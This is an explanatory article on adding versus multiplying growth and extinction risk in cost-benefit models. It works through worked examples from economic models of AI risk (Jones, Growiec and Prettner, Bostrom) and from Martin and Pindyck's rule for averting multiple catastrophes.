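# Adding versus multiplying growth and ruin in cost-benefit models of catastrophe

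## What does it mean to add or to multiply growth and ruin?

In a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst judges a decision by adding up its gains and subtracting its losses, all in the same unit. Governments apply this method to railways and flood defences, and economists have also applied it to technologies, such as advanced AI, that could make people far richer but could also end human life. Analysing these technologies requires combining growth with ruin, an outcome from which there is no recovery, usually human extinction. In an additive structure, the analyst subtracts ruin from the gains as a loss of set size. In a multiplicative structure, growth and survival compound, so one ruin sets all later value to zero. The choice of structure can decide whether a gamble looks worth taking, but it is easy to misdescribe because "multiplicative" can refer to any of three features of a model.

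### The basic quantities

An uncertain gain or loss usually enters the analysis as an expected value. The analyst multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so a 1% chance of losing £1 billion counts as a loss of £10 million. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which AI could destroy civilisation, gives the general form for a loss L that only an event E can cause:

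E[L] = P(E) × E[L | E]

The expected loss is the probability of the event times the average loss if it happens. The formula doesn't specify how large L should be when the event is extinction. According to the paper, setting that value requires explicit choices about consequences and values.

Money is a poor unit for very large gains, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Economists therefore convert consumption c into utility, a measure of how good life is at that level of consumption. A common form is

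u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1

Here γ is the curvature of utility, which sets how fast extra consumption loses value, and ū is a constant that sets how much better life is than death, with the utility of death at zero. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) chose ū to fit what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Those payments imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times annual consumption per person, which is about $40,000. Jones writes this ratio as v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption.

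If today's consumption is 1, logarithmic utility is u = 6 + ln c, and utility with a curvature of 2 is u = 7 − 1/c. Both equal 6 today. Logarithmic utility can rise without limit, though slowly, while the second function stays below 7 however rich people become. A planner who uses the second function therefore has little to gain from even a miraculous technology.

The hazard rate δ is the probability of ruin per unit of time, given survival so far. The survival probability, the chance that ruin has not happened by date t, comes from multiplying the chances of getting through each period. With a constant hazard rate it is

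S(t) = e^(−δt)

A hazard of 1% a year for 40 years leaves a survival probability of about 0.67. Subtracting 1% forty times would give 0.60, which is too low because the risk in year 40 applies only if humanity has survived until then. A constant hazard, however small, also makes ruin certain eventually. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) points out that permanent survival has a positive probability only if the hazard rates of all future years have a finite sum.

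Discounting gives later benefits less weight than earlier ones. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) states the usual formula for British public projects, which divides expected benefits minus expected costs at date t by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* (2026) sets r at 3.5% for the first 30 years. Of this, 0.5 points are pure time preference, meaning impatience for its own sake, and 1.0 point is an allowance for catastrophic risk. The remaining 2.0 points reflect the expectation that people will be richer later and will value an extra pound less (2% growth times a curvature of 1). At this rate, a benefit of £1 million in year 30 counts as about £356,000 today.

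The Treasury adds its catastrophe term to the other percentages, but the term works as a multiplier on the benefit itself. In continuous time the reason is a line of algebra:

e^(−(ρ+δ)t) = e^(−ρt) × e^(−δt)

Adding a hazard rate δ to a discount rate ρ gives the same weight as multiplying the discount factor by the survival probability. Without the Treasury's 1.0-point catastrophe term, the £1 million in year 30 would count as about £477,000. The term reduces that by a quarter, which is also roughly the chance of ruin over 30 years at 1% a year. However, the term covers natural disasters and other shocks that appraisals normally leave out, plus a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with incomes, so it is not an estimate of extinction risk. Discounting for impatience and discounting for the chance of ruin use the same formula but have different justifications.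 For projects that run beyond 50 years, the Treasury asks for a second calculation that removes pure time preference but keeps the catastrophe term.

### Three choices behind one word

A modeller must decide how ruin enters the path of the future. The additive way is to add up the value of all periods as if nothing went wrong and then subtract the probability of ruin times a loss L, fixed in advance. The multiplicative way treats ruin as an absorbing state, a state that a process cannot leave once it has entered it, and weights every later period by the chance of still being there. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an earlier version of the paper with Trammell, does this with the integral

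U = ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(c_t) × M_t dt

where M_t is the survival probability. He assumes that utility is zero for ever after a catastrophe. This is exact for extinction, and he regards it as a fair approximation for a war that sends humanity permanently back to the Stone Age. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, a study of climate collapse, need less than that. In their model people may live on at subsistence level after the collapse, provided that nothing anyone does beforehand can change how they live. The loss is then the gap between that life and the one that the collapse interrupted.

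Aschenbrenner's integral multiplies by survival, yet it still adds up the utilities of successive moments. That addition is a separate choice, about how to combine the welfare of periods. Bommier and colleagues compare the usual sum with a product. For a history with utilities u₁, u₂ and so on, their alternative amounts to

U = (1 − e^(−εu₁) × e^(−εu₂) × …) / ε

The parameter ε measures how strongly the planner dislikes risk to the total welfare of a history. Economists call such preferences "multiplicative", and a paper may use the term without referring to growth rates.

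An analyst can average over uncertainty by taking the expected value of consumption or the expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of utility. Both are ensemble averages, taken over all possible outcomes at one date. Another approach uses a time average, which is the growth rate of a single path over a long time. Writers who favour this approach often call the underlying process multiplicative, because wealth in each period is the previous period's wealth times a growth factor.

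None of these decisions determines any of the others. Bommier and colleagues stress that maximising expected utility does not determine how consumption at different dates combines into the utility of a whole history. For example, their two models use the same hazard rate, survival formula and expected-utility rule, and differ only in how they combine periods.

### A two-year example

Suppose the world lasts at most two years and utility today is 6, as in the calibration above. Without a new technology, utility stays at 6 in the second year. With it, utility rises to 7 in the second year, but there is a 10% chance that everybody dies between the two years. Under logarithmic utility, a rise from 6 to 7 means consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7. The table evaluates this gamble under five combinations of the choices; the product in the fourth row uses ε = 0.2.

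| How ruin enters | How the years combine | Quantity averaged | Without the technology | With the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set loss of 6 | Sum | Utility | 12 | 6 + 7 − 0.1 × 6 = 12.4 |
| Survival factor | Sum | Utility | 12 | 6 + 0.9 × 7 = 12.3 |
| Survival factor | Sum | Consumption | 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 3.4 |
| Survival factor | Product | Utility | 4.55 | 4.52 |
| Consumption falls to zero | Growth factors multiply | Logarithm of growth | 0 | Minus infinity |

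The row that resembles Aschenbrenner's integral is 6 + 0.9 × 7. It multiplies by the chance of survival and adds across the years, so a reader could call the model additive or multiplicative, depending on which part of the formula they mean.

Subtracting a set loss L of 6, one year of life at today's standard, gives nearly the same answer. The answers differ by 0.1 because L leaves out the improvement, which ruin has a 10% chance of destroying. If L were 7, the two calculations would agree exactly. Subtraction is therefore not wrong in itself. It can represent any one-off gamble with ruin if L equals the continuation value, which is the expected welfare of everything that ruin would destroy. It goes wrong when L stays fixed while growth raises the continuation value. If the technology raised second-year utility to 12, the set loss of 6 would give 17.4 and the survival factor would give 16.8,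 so the gap would grow from 0.1 to 0.6.

Replacing the sum with the product changes the answer from a narrow yes to a narrow no, even though the probabilities and consequences are the same. The planner who uses the product gives extra weight to the worst history, in which people live for one year and then nobody lives at all. The lost year contributes a factor of e^0, which is one, so multiplicative preferences do not involve multiplying by zero, although the two ideas share a name.

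The choice of what to average matters more than whether growth and ruin are added or multiplied. Maximising expected consumption strongly favours the technology, while maximising expected utility makes the decision close. A planner who follows the log-growth rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of growth, refuses the technology. Much of the apparent conflict between the last two rules comes from the value each assigns to ruin. Under the log-growth rule that value is minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, so the planner would refuse even if the chance of ruin were one in a billion. The expected-utility planner also uses a logarithm but sets the utility of death at zero, six units below today's level, so a finite gain can outweigh a small chance of ruin.

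### Harm within a history and the end of a history

Economists modelled growth with harmful side effects long before they modelled extinction. In Stokey's *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998), the side effect is pollution, which first rises and then falls as income grows. Aschenbrenner draws on that work but distinguishes his subject from it. He writes that Stokey's pollution "additively reduces utility", while a risk to the survival of civilisation is "a quite different concern". In the two-year example, pollution that made the second year worse by 0.5 would give a total of 6 + 7 − 0.5 = 12.5. If there were a third year, people could spend it cleaning up. Ruin would remove both later years and any chance to respond.

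The mathematics of the two harms can look almost the same. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the hazard function

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of feasible consumption that society actually takes, and δ̄, α and β are positive constants. They describe it as closely analogous to Stokey's damage function. Better technology raises the harm, and giving up some consumption lowers it. In Stokey's model the resulting number comes off the utility of people who are alive. In theirs it is the probability, per unit of time, that there will be no more people. Anyone comparing such models has to look past the function to the place where its output goes.

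A harm can be multiplicative without being terminal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast their catastrophes with those in Martin and Pindyck's work, which are equivalent to proportional cuts in consumption. A 20% cut multiplies consumption by 0.8, and later growth can make up the loss. Rich and poor people would give up the same share of income to avoid such a cut. Extinction is terminal, and the share people would give up to avoid it can also depend on their income. As people grow richer, another year of life becomes worth more relative to another unit of consumption, and with enough curvature in the utility function, a rich society will sacrifice a larger share of its consumption for safety than a poor one.

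One person's death can be a harm within a history that continues. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models people who face both a personal risk of dying and a shared risk of extinction, and who get some utility from what their children will consume. Both risks give people a reason to consume early. Having children offsets part of the impatience that personal mortality creates, because somebody the parent cares about lives on. Extinction risk increased impatience in every scenario in the paper.

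The same divide appears in discount rates, where the two kinds of risk have opposite effects. In their 2026 review for the Treasury, the independent advisers Freeman and Groom recommend lowering the risk-free rate by 0.5 percentage points to allow for rare economic disasters such as very deep recessions. Such a disaster would leave people poorer, so an extra pound would do them more good than usual, and that possibility is a reason to save more for the future. The chance that nobody will be there to receive the pound raises the rate instead.

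## How do the main AI growth models combine growth and extinction?

Most economic models of AI and extinction multiply welfare by the chance of survival and add up almost everything else, including the utilities of different people and different years. Jones, a Stanford economist, set this pattern in a 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. Several later models have nearly the same structure, yet the highest extinction risk at which AI still raises expected welfare ranges from 97% to about one in 90,000. The range comes from the models' assumptions, especially about how fast extra consumption loses value, what a year of life is worth, and whether AI would also lengthen lives.

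### Choosing how long to run a dangerous technology

Jones first asks how long a society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. After T years of use, consumption per person is

c = c₀ × e^(gT)

and the survival probability is e^(−δT), where g is the growth rate and δ the hazard rate. He simplifies the timing by assuming that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that survivors then consume c for ever. There are N people, and discounting at rate ρ makes an endless stream of utility u(c) worth u(c)/ρ today. Expected welfare is therefore

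EU = e^(−δT) × N × u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ

The planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximises this quantity, has only T to choose. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives

−δ + g × u′(c)c / u(c) = 0

The fraction is the inverse of v(c), the value of a year of life in years of consumption. The planner should therefore stop at the consumption level c* where

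v(c*) = g / δ

N and ρ cancel because growth and extinction affect the same people over the same future. Another year of AI brings extra growth of g and a probability δ of losing lives worth v(c). Growth makes life more valuable relative to further consumption, so at some point the risk outweighs the extra growth for the planner. Since v(c) is 6 in the United States today, AI that delivers 10% growth is worth starting only if the hazard is below 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year.

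With 10% growth and a hazard of 1% a year, Jones obtains these results:

| Curvature of utility γ | Rise in consumption | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

In every row the planner waits for v(c) to rise from 6 to 10. Under logarithmic utility v(c) is 6 + ln c, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With a curvature of 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher. If the hazard is 2% a year, g/δ is 5. The value of life, v(c), already exceeds that at the start, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature.

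The one-in-three gamble in the first row is modestly better than never using the AI. Utility after 40 years is 10, and multiplying by a survival probability of 0.67 gives 6.7, compared with 6 without the AI. Jones calls both of his hazard rates "completely made up" and says he chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. The table is therefore good evidence that the answer depends sharply on curvature, but not a reliable basis for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

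The same rule implies that poorer people should accept more risk from AI than richer people. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v(c) of 2.5 and would accept a hazard of up to 4% a year, while someone who consumes twice the average has a v(c) of 13 and would accept at most 0.8%. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, quotes Jones as worrying that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

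### Which operations are products and which are sums

Written out in full, expected welfare in this model is

e^(−δT) × (utility added over people and years) + (1 − e^(−δT)) × 0

This is an expected value, a sum over two possible outcomes. It looks like a product only because Jones sets the utility of death at zero, so the second term disappears. He notes that any other number would have worked. Subtracting 100 from the total welfare of both outcomes would give the formula two visible terms without changing the planner's choices.

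Multiplying welfare with AI by the probability of survival is the same as subtracting the probability of extinction times that welfare. As in the two-year example, the loss grows as people become richer.

If humanity survives, Jones sums utility over people and years in the usual way, so a good year can make up for a bad one, whether for the same person or someone else. Growth compounds, but the model converts consumption into utility before multiplying by the probability of survival, which is why the curvature of the utility function matters so much. If utility were linear, v(c) would always be 1, and with g/δ at 10 the planner would never stop. Expected consumption would grow by about 9% a year while the probability of human survival fell towards zero.

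### A single risk, taken at once

In his second model Jones replaces the choice of T with a yes-or-no decision. Adopting AI kills everyone at once with probability p. If that does not happen, growth is faster for ever, and people may also live longer. Welfare is again a discounted sum,

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) × N_t × u(c_t) dt

where the population N_t grows at the birth rate b minus the mortality rate m. The planner adopts AI if (1 − p) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI). The highest acceptable risk is therefore

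p* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

With a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. Without AI, Jones assumes 2% growth, 1% mortality and a value of 1% for ρ − b. Mortality acts like extra discounting because it shrinks the population, so the total discount rate is 2%. If people always had the maximum utility of 7, welfare would be 7/0.02 = 350. Their utility falls short of that by 1/c, which shrinks by 2% a year as consumption grows, so the total shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 and welfare is 325. With 10% growth, the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 8, and welfare is about 342. The cutoff is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%.

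Jones also considers a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite immediately. That removes the whole shortfall but can't raise welfare above 350, so the cutoff rises only to 7.1%. Halving mortality does far more, because it lowers the discount rate to 1.5% and raises the value of the maximum itself from 350 to 467. His main results are:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
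|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ, the curvature of utility, is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for a singularity. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1.

Mortality has a large effect because utility flattens out as consumption rises but not as years of life are added. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) says that each person dies either from cancer or from AI and that only the total risk matters. However, part of the gain in the model comes from additional people, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. He checks this with a simpler model in which the same number of people are born each year and lifespans double. With no discounting, the planner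 would still accept an extinction risk of up to 50%.

Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the cutoff. When Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, the cutoff for a singularity with a curvature of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. The total discount rate is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so a future with AI is worth about eleven times as much before counting the extra consumption. This result is fragile because both discount rates are very close to zero.

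### One in ten people, or a one-in-ten chance of everyone

Jones ends by warning that the planner in his model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction. Each individual faces a 10% chance of dying in both cases. The two are equivalent because the planner adds utilities over people and then over outcomes. With N people who each have utility u, welfare is 0.9 × N × u if 10% of them die for certain, and expected welfare is the same if there is a 10% chance that everyone dies.

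In the second model, the two risks match even in their long-run effects, because the population grows at a fixed rate. Losing a tenth of the people today means a tenth fewer people at every later date. A model that let populations recover from disasters, as real ones often have, would make extinction worse than its share of deaths suggests. Jones writes that many people feel the two risks should not count equally, and that following this instinct could lead to lower cutoffs.

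The same symmetry appears in the mathematics of discounting. *The Paradox of Doom* notes that Blanchard derived exponential discounting in 1985 from a constant risk of individual death alone, and that Chichilnisky later derived the same formula from a risk of extinction. Because the formula contains only the total hazard, it cannot distinguish a society that replaces its dead from one that goes extinct.

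### A hazard that rises with consumption

In Jones's models, becoming richer does not make the next year more dangerous. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for this possibility. They study AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and they assume that growth explodes only if such AI takes over society's main decisions. Their measure of welfare has the same form as Aschenbrenner's integral:

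W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × u(C(t)) × S(t) dt

where S(t) is the survival probability. In one version the hazard rate is ε × ln C(t), so it rises by a steady amount each year while consumption grows exponentially. Growth now affects the product twice, by raising utility and by lowering survival. For a society that starts at subsistence, the expected time to extinction is √(π / (2εg)). With ε at 0.001, that is about 177 years if growth is 5% a year and about 72 years if growth is 30%. Nothing that people do in this version lowers the hazard, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model society can give up consumption to reduce it.

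Growiec and Prettner compare each scenario with a world that never hands control to AI and grows at 1.75% a year. These are their results for 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%:

| Curvature γ | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | Highest acceptable one-off risk | Highest acceptable ceiling on a rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 years | Anything below 100% | 8.9% a year |
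| 1 | 42 years | 45% | 1.7% a year |
| 1.5 | 196 years | 0.28% | 0.009% a year |
| 2 | 379 years | 0.0012% | 0.00004% a year |

The result changes at a curvature of 1. With a curvature of 0.7, utility eventually grows at 0.3 × 30% = 9% a year, faster than the 3% discount rate, so welfare without extinction is infinite. Multiplying it by any positive chance of survival leaves it infinite. With a curvature above 1, utility approaches a ceiling, so further growth soon adds little, while extinction still destroys everything. In the version where the hazard follows ln C, Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with a curvature of 1.5 should never build such AI, though strictly they found that any acceptable value of ε was too small for their numerical method to distinguish from zero.

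These cutoffs are far lower than Jones's, and curvature cannot explain the difference. At a curvature of 2 and 10% growth, Jones's cutoff is 4.9%, while Growiec and Prettner's is less than 0.001%. Jones sets the level of utility so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at subsistence. Their cutoffs imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times subsistence, so people are already very close to maximum utility. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at a curvature of 1.5, and about 47,000 at a curvature of 2. Using Jones's value of six instead, with everything else unchanged, would raise the one-off cutoff at a curvature of 1.5 from 0.28% to about 16%. Growiec and Prettner describe their results as robust to many parameter choices. That is fair for growth and discount rates, but the extremely low cutoffs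 in the last two rows depend heavily on where they set utility to zero.

The starting level of consumption also affects the final column. In the ceiling version, the hazard rises with consumption towards a fixed limit, but at 47,000 times subsistence it starts at about 90% of that limit, so the column shows results for a nearly constant hazard. The version with ln C is the better test of a hazard that grows with wealth.

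The two economists also allow for AI that begins with the right goals and later goes wrong because it cannot correct them. They write the probability of doom as

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the probability that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start, and p₄ that it cannot correct them later. Probabilities multiply along each path, and the two paths add. If all four are 50%, the total is 19%. In the baseline case the planner accepts a 1.2% chance of the delayed failure if it comes after 50 years, compared with 0.28% for immediate extinction. The welfare integral adds up years, so fifty good years still count after the end has come, and discounting shrinks the loss of everything later.

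Growiec and Prettner share Jones's concern about treating personal deaths and extinction alike. They suggest that any extra aversion to extinction would add to the discount rate ρ. This works for a hazard that continues over time, because the hazard and ρ appear in the same exponent, but it fails for a single immediate risk. At a curvature of 2, their cutoff for immediate extinction is about six times higher at a discount rate of 5% than at 0.2%, so raising ρ would make the planner less cautious.

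### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given and asks what safety is worth. Society has income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The one-off probability of extinction p(x) falls as spending rises, and the planner maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) × β × V

where V is the utility of the rest of people's lives and β is a discount factor. Only the future carries the survival factor, because extinction comes at the end of the first period and leaves today's consumption untouched. Safety spending does not change V, so subtracting p(x) × βV as a set loss would give exactly the same answer.

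The best level of spending is the point where the last unit of consumption given up costs as much utility as the resulting fall in risk gains. Jones rearranges this condition into

s / (1 − s) = η × p × (value of remaining life)

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending, and the value of remaining life is a multiple of a year's consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and a cautious η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

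His baseline is less cautious. It assumes a 1% risk over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The planner then spends 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, average spending is 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of them the best amount is zero, because the risk is tiny or the spending achieves little. These figures count only people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size raises baseline spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

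Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question with logarithmic utility and get a much larger number. Their planner would permanently give up 87.5% of annual consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. That risk is ten times larger than in Jones's baseline, and the sacrifice eliminates it completely and protects a future with 30% annual growth. Their calculation leaves out the effectiveness of safety spending, which greatly limits Jones's estimate.

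### Life-years, fixed losses and safety limits

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, removes consumption from the simplest version of the problem and counts years of life. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that AI far more capable than humans could extend this to 1,400 years by defeating ageing. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. His general cutoff is

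p* = 1 − (q₀m₁) / (q₁m₀)

where q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after, and m₀ and m₁ are the mortality rates. Since life expectancy is 1/m, this has the same form as Jones's cutoff, with quality-adjusted life-years in place of welfare.

The 97% cutoff assumes that all 1,400 years count in full. If AI extended remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the cutoff would be 33%. Bostrom later introduces a 3% discount rate, which would lower the cutoff in this first model to about 44%. He also deliberately leaves out everyone not yet born, so the only loss from extinction is the deaths of people now alive. Extinction is a greater loss for Jones's planner, who counts future births.

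Both Jones's second model and Bostrom's first one treat the decision as now or never. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extends Jones's work and lets society pause while safety improves. According to an August 2025 correction to the post, the original code had found local rather than global optima, and the corrected code favoured a pause in some cases where the original had not.

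*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) applies the same two-outcome structure to share prices. A singularity ends in extinction with probability ξ, and otherwise AI companies receive a larger share of all dividends. The model uses Jones's idea that extinction is most likely in the same circumstances that would produce enormous growth. Shares in AI companies can protect a household against being left behind by the boom, but they have no value to anyone if humanity goes extinct.

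A fixed loss does appear in some of this literature. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players who race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks. A planner who cared about both would deploy only if the value V of the technology exceeded

V* = (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability of avoiding ruin, D is the loss that ruin causes each player, and I is a cost subtracted whether or not ruin occurs. If I is 10 and D is 100, the threshold is 33 when π is 90% and 220 when π is 50%. D does not depend on V, so the loss from ruin is the same however good the future would have been. A large enough prize therefore justifies any risk of ruin short of certainty. Jones's planner behaves this way only if utility has no upper bound.

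Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports the probability of catastrophe and the value of the services that customers receive separately, without converting one into the other. His model describes an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Monthly hazards add up to a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.39 corresponds to 75%. In his main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk. Doing safety research first lowers the risk to 8% and reduces the value of the services customers receive over five years by 13%. The scenario is based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measured data.

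A regulator in this model sets a ceiling on the monthly hazard instead of a price on extinction, but the ceiling still implies an acceptable level of risk. The AI Futures Project suggests 1% a month as an example. A hazard at that level for 30 months, the longest development period in Gan's scenario, would give a 26% chance of catastrophe. At a curvature of 2, Jones's planner would accept about a fifth of that risk for 10% growth alone, and slightly more than that risk if AI also halved mortality.

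## When can the expected losses of separate risks be added up?

The AI growth models mostly cover a single danger, but governments have to decide about several dangers and projects at once. Adding expected losses is accurate when one loss does not change the size or value of another. Small public projects nearly meet this condition, but projects large enough to change how rich society is do not. Risks of ruin also fail to meet it, because humanity can go extinct only once.

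### Why ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds

For any two losses in the same unit,

E[L₁ + L₂] = E[L₁] + E[L₂]

Suppose a flood has a 1% chance of destroying £1 billion of property in one town, and a fire has a 2% chance of destroying £500 million in another. Each expected loss is £10 million, so the total is £20 million, even if fires are more likely in flood years. Adding them works only if the total loss is the sum of the separate losses. If the flood and the fire threatened the same houses, adding would count some of them twice.

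The analyst must also convert money into welfare. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show why this causes little trouble for small projects. If society spends e₁ on one project and e₂ on another, the change in welfare W is approximately

ΔW ≈ e₁W₁ + e₂W₂ + ½(e₁²W₁₁ + 2e₁e₂W₁₂ + e₂²W₂₂)

W₁ and W₂ are the net gains per unit spent on each project, and the terms with double subscripts measure how those gains change as spending rises. Only the term with e₁e₂ links the two projects. If each project costs 0.1% of national consumption, e₁e₂ is one millionth, so the analyst can safely approve every project whose benefit exceeds its cost. At 30% each, e₁e₂ is 9%, and the value of one project may depend heavily on whether the other goes ahead.

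### Adding probabilities of ruin

Suppose humanity faces ten independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of causing extinction. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of extinction is about 65%. The probabilities sum to 1, which is the expected number of dangers that would cause extinction if each could do so regardless of the others. This sum overstates the chance of extinction because it counts extinction more than once in futures where several of the dangers would have caused it.

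Adding up separate risks gives an upper limit on the chance of ruin, and the error is small when the total risk is small. Ten independent 1% risks sum to 10%, while the true chance of ruin is 9.6%. The error also depends on how the risks are related. If there were ten 10% risks and no two could happen together, the sum of 100% would be correct. If a single cause triggered all ten, the chance of ruin would be only 10%.

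Hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added when the dangers are independent. A 10% risk corresponds to a total hazard of −ln 0.9, or 0.105. Ten such risks have a combined hazard of 1.05, so the probability of surviving all of them is e^(−1.05), or 35%. Gan's model adds up monthly hazards for the same reason.

The value of removing one danger depends on how many others remain. Removing one of the ten raises the chance of survival from 35% to 39%, because the other nine will probably cause extinction anyway. Removing the last one after the other nine are gone raises it from 90% to 100%. If ten separate appraisals each took the other nine dangers as given, their gains would add up to 39 percentage points, whereas carrying out all ten projects would gain 65. Adding up separate benefits can therefore undervalue a programme of protection against ruin.

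### Averting several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck model catastrophes as permanent proportional cuts in consumption rather than extinctions. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by society's willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption it would permanently give up. The cost of averting it is also a permanent share of consumption.

In their simplest example, consumption is 1 today and would be 1 at a later date, but two catastrophes will each halve it before then. If society averts neither, later consumption is 0.25. With a curvature of 2, utility is −1/C, where C is consumption, so total welfare without discounting is −1 − 4 = −5. The table shows the result of each policy. Its final column uses a slightly higher cost than the original example.

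| Policy | Welfare before costs | If each project costs 35% | If each project costs 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Avert one | −3 | −4.62 | −4.84 |
| Avert both | −2 | −4.73 | −5.20 |

Society would pay up to 40% of consumption to avert either catastrophe, because −3/0.6 = −5. At a cost of 35% each, either project is therefore worth doing on its own, yet averting one catastrophe is better than averting both. At 38% each, either project is still worth doing on its own, but doing both is worse than doing nothing.

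Averting one catastrophe makes averting the other less valuable, because each catastrophe does more harm if the other also happens. While both threaten, averting one prevents a fall in later consumption from 0.5 to 0.25, which would reduce utility by 2 units. Once society has averted the other, the same project prevents a fall from 1 to 0.5, which would reduce utility by only 1 unit. Willingness to pay drops from 40% to 33%, the same as if there had only ever been one catastrophe. Paying 35% for the second project would therefore lower welfare, from −3 to −3.08, even if the first project had been free.

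When utility has a curvature above 1, a background risk of poverty makes it more valuable to prevent another fall in consumption. By contrast, a background risk of extinction reduces the value of preventing extinction from another cause, because fewer people are likely to be around to benefit.

### The rule for choosing

In the full model, each type of catastrophe can strike repeatedly, at random dates but at a constant average rate. Every strike multiplies consumption by a random fraction. For a catastrophe that society would pay a share w to avert, at a cost of a share τ, Martin and Pindyck define

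B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

These convert the two shares into proportional changes in utility. For any curvature above 1, society should choose the set of catastrophes that maximises

V = (1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / ((1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × …)

where the sum and the product cover only the catastrophes in the set, and doing nothing gives V = 1. Martin and Pindyck summarise the rule as "Benefits Add, Costs Multiply".

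The benefits add because each type of catastrophe lowers the model's effective discount rate by a fixed amount, so removing several types raises the rate by the sum of those amounts. Costs multiply because taking 20% of consumption and then 10% of the remainder leaves 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the original consumption.

If society is already going to avert catastrophe 1, it should avert catastrophe 2 as well only if

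B₂ / K₂ > 1 + B₁

Suppose the curvature is 3. Averting catastrophe 1 is worth 60% of consumption and costs 20%, while averting catastrophe 2 is worth 20% and costs 10%. B₁ is then 5.25, so B₂/K₂ must exceed 6.25 for averting catastrophe 2 to be worthwhile. It is only 2.4, so society should not avert catastrophe 2, even though the benefit is twice the cost.

A planner also has to compare whole combinations of projects, because starting with the best single project and then adding others can miss the best combination. In another of the paper's examples, with a curvature of 2, averting one large catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%. Averting either of two smaller catastrophes is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. Averting only the large one gives V = 1.33, the highest value for any single project. Averting all three gives 1.37, but averting just the two smaller ones gives 1.41.

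Small catastrophes cause the same problem if there are enough of them. If averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert about 17 of them at a curvature of 2 and about six at a curvature of 4, no matter how many more there are. Martin and Pindyck (2014) point out in the working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes* that paying to avert every one of a very large number of small catastrophes would reduce consumption almost to zero.

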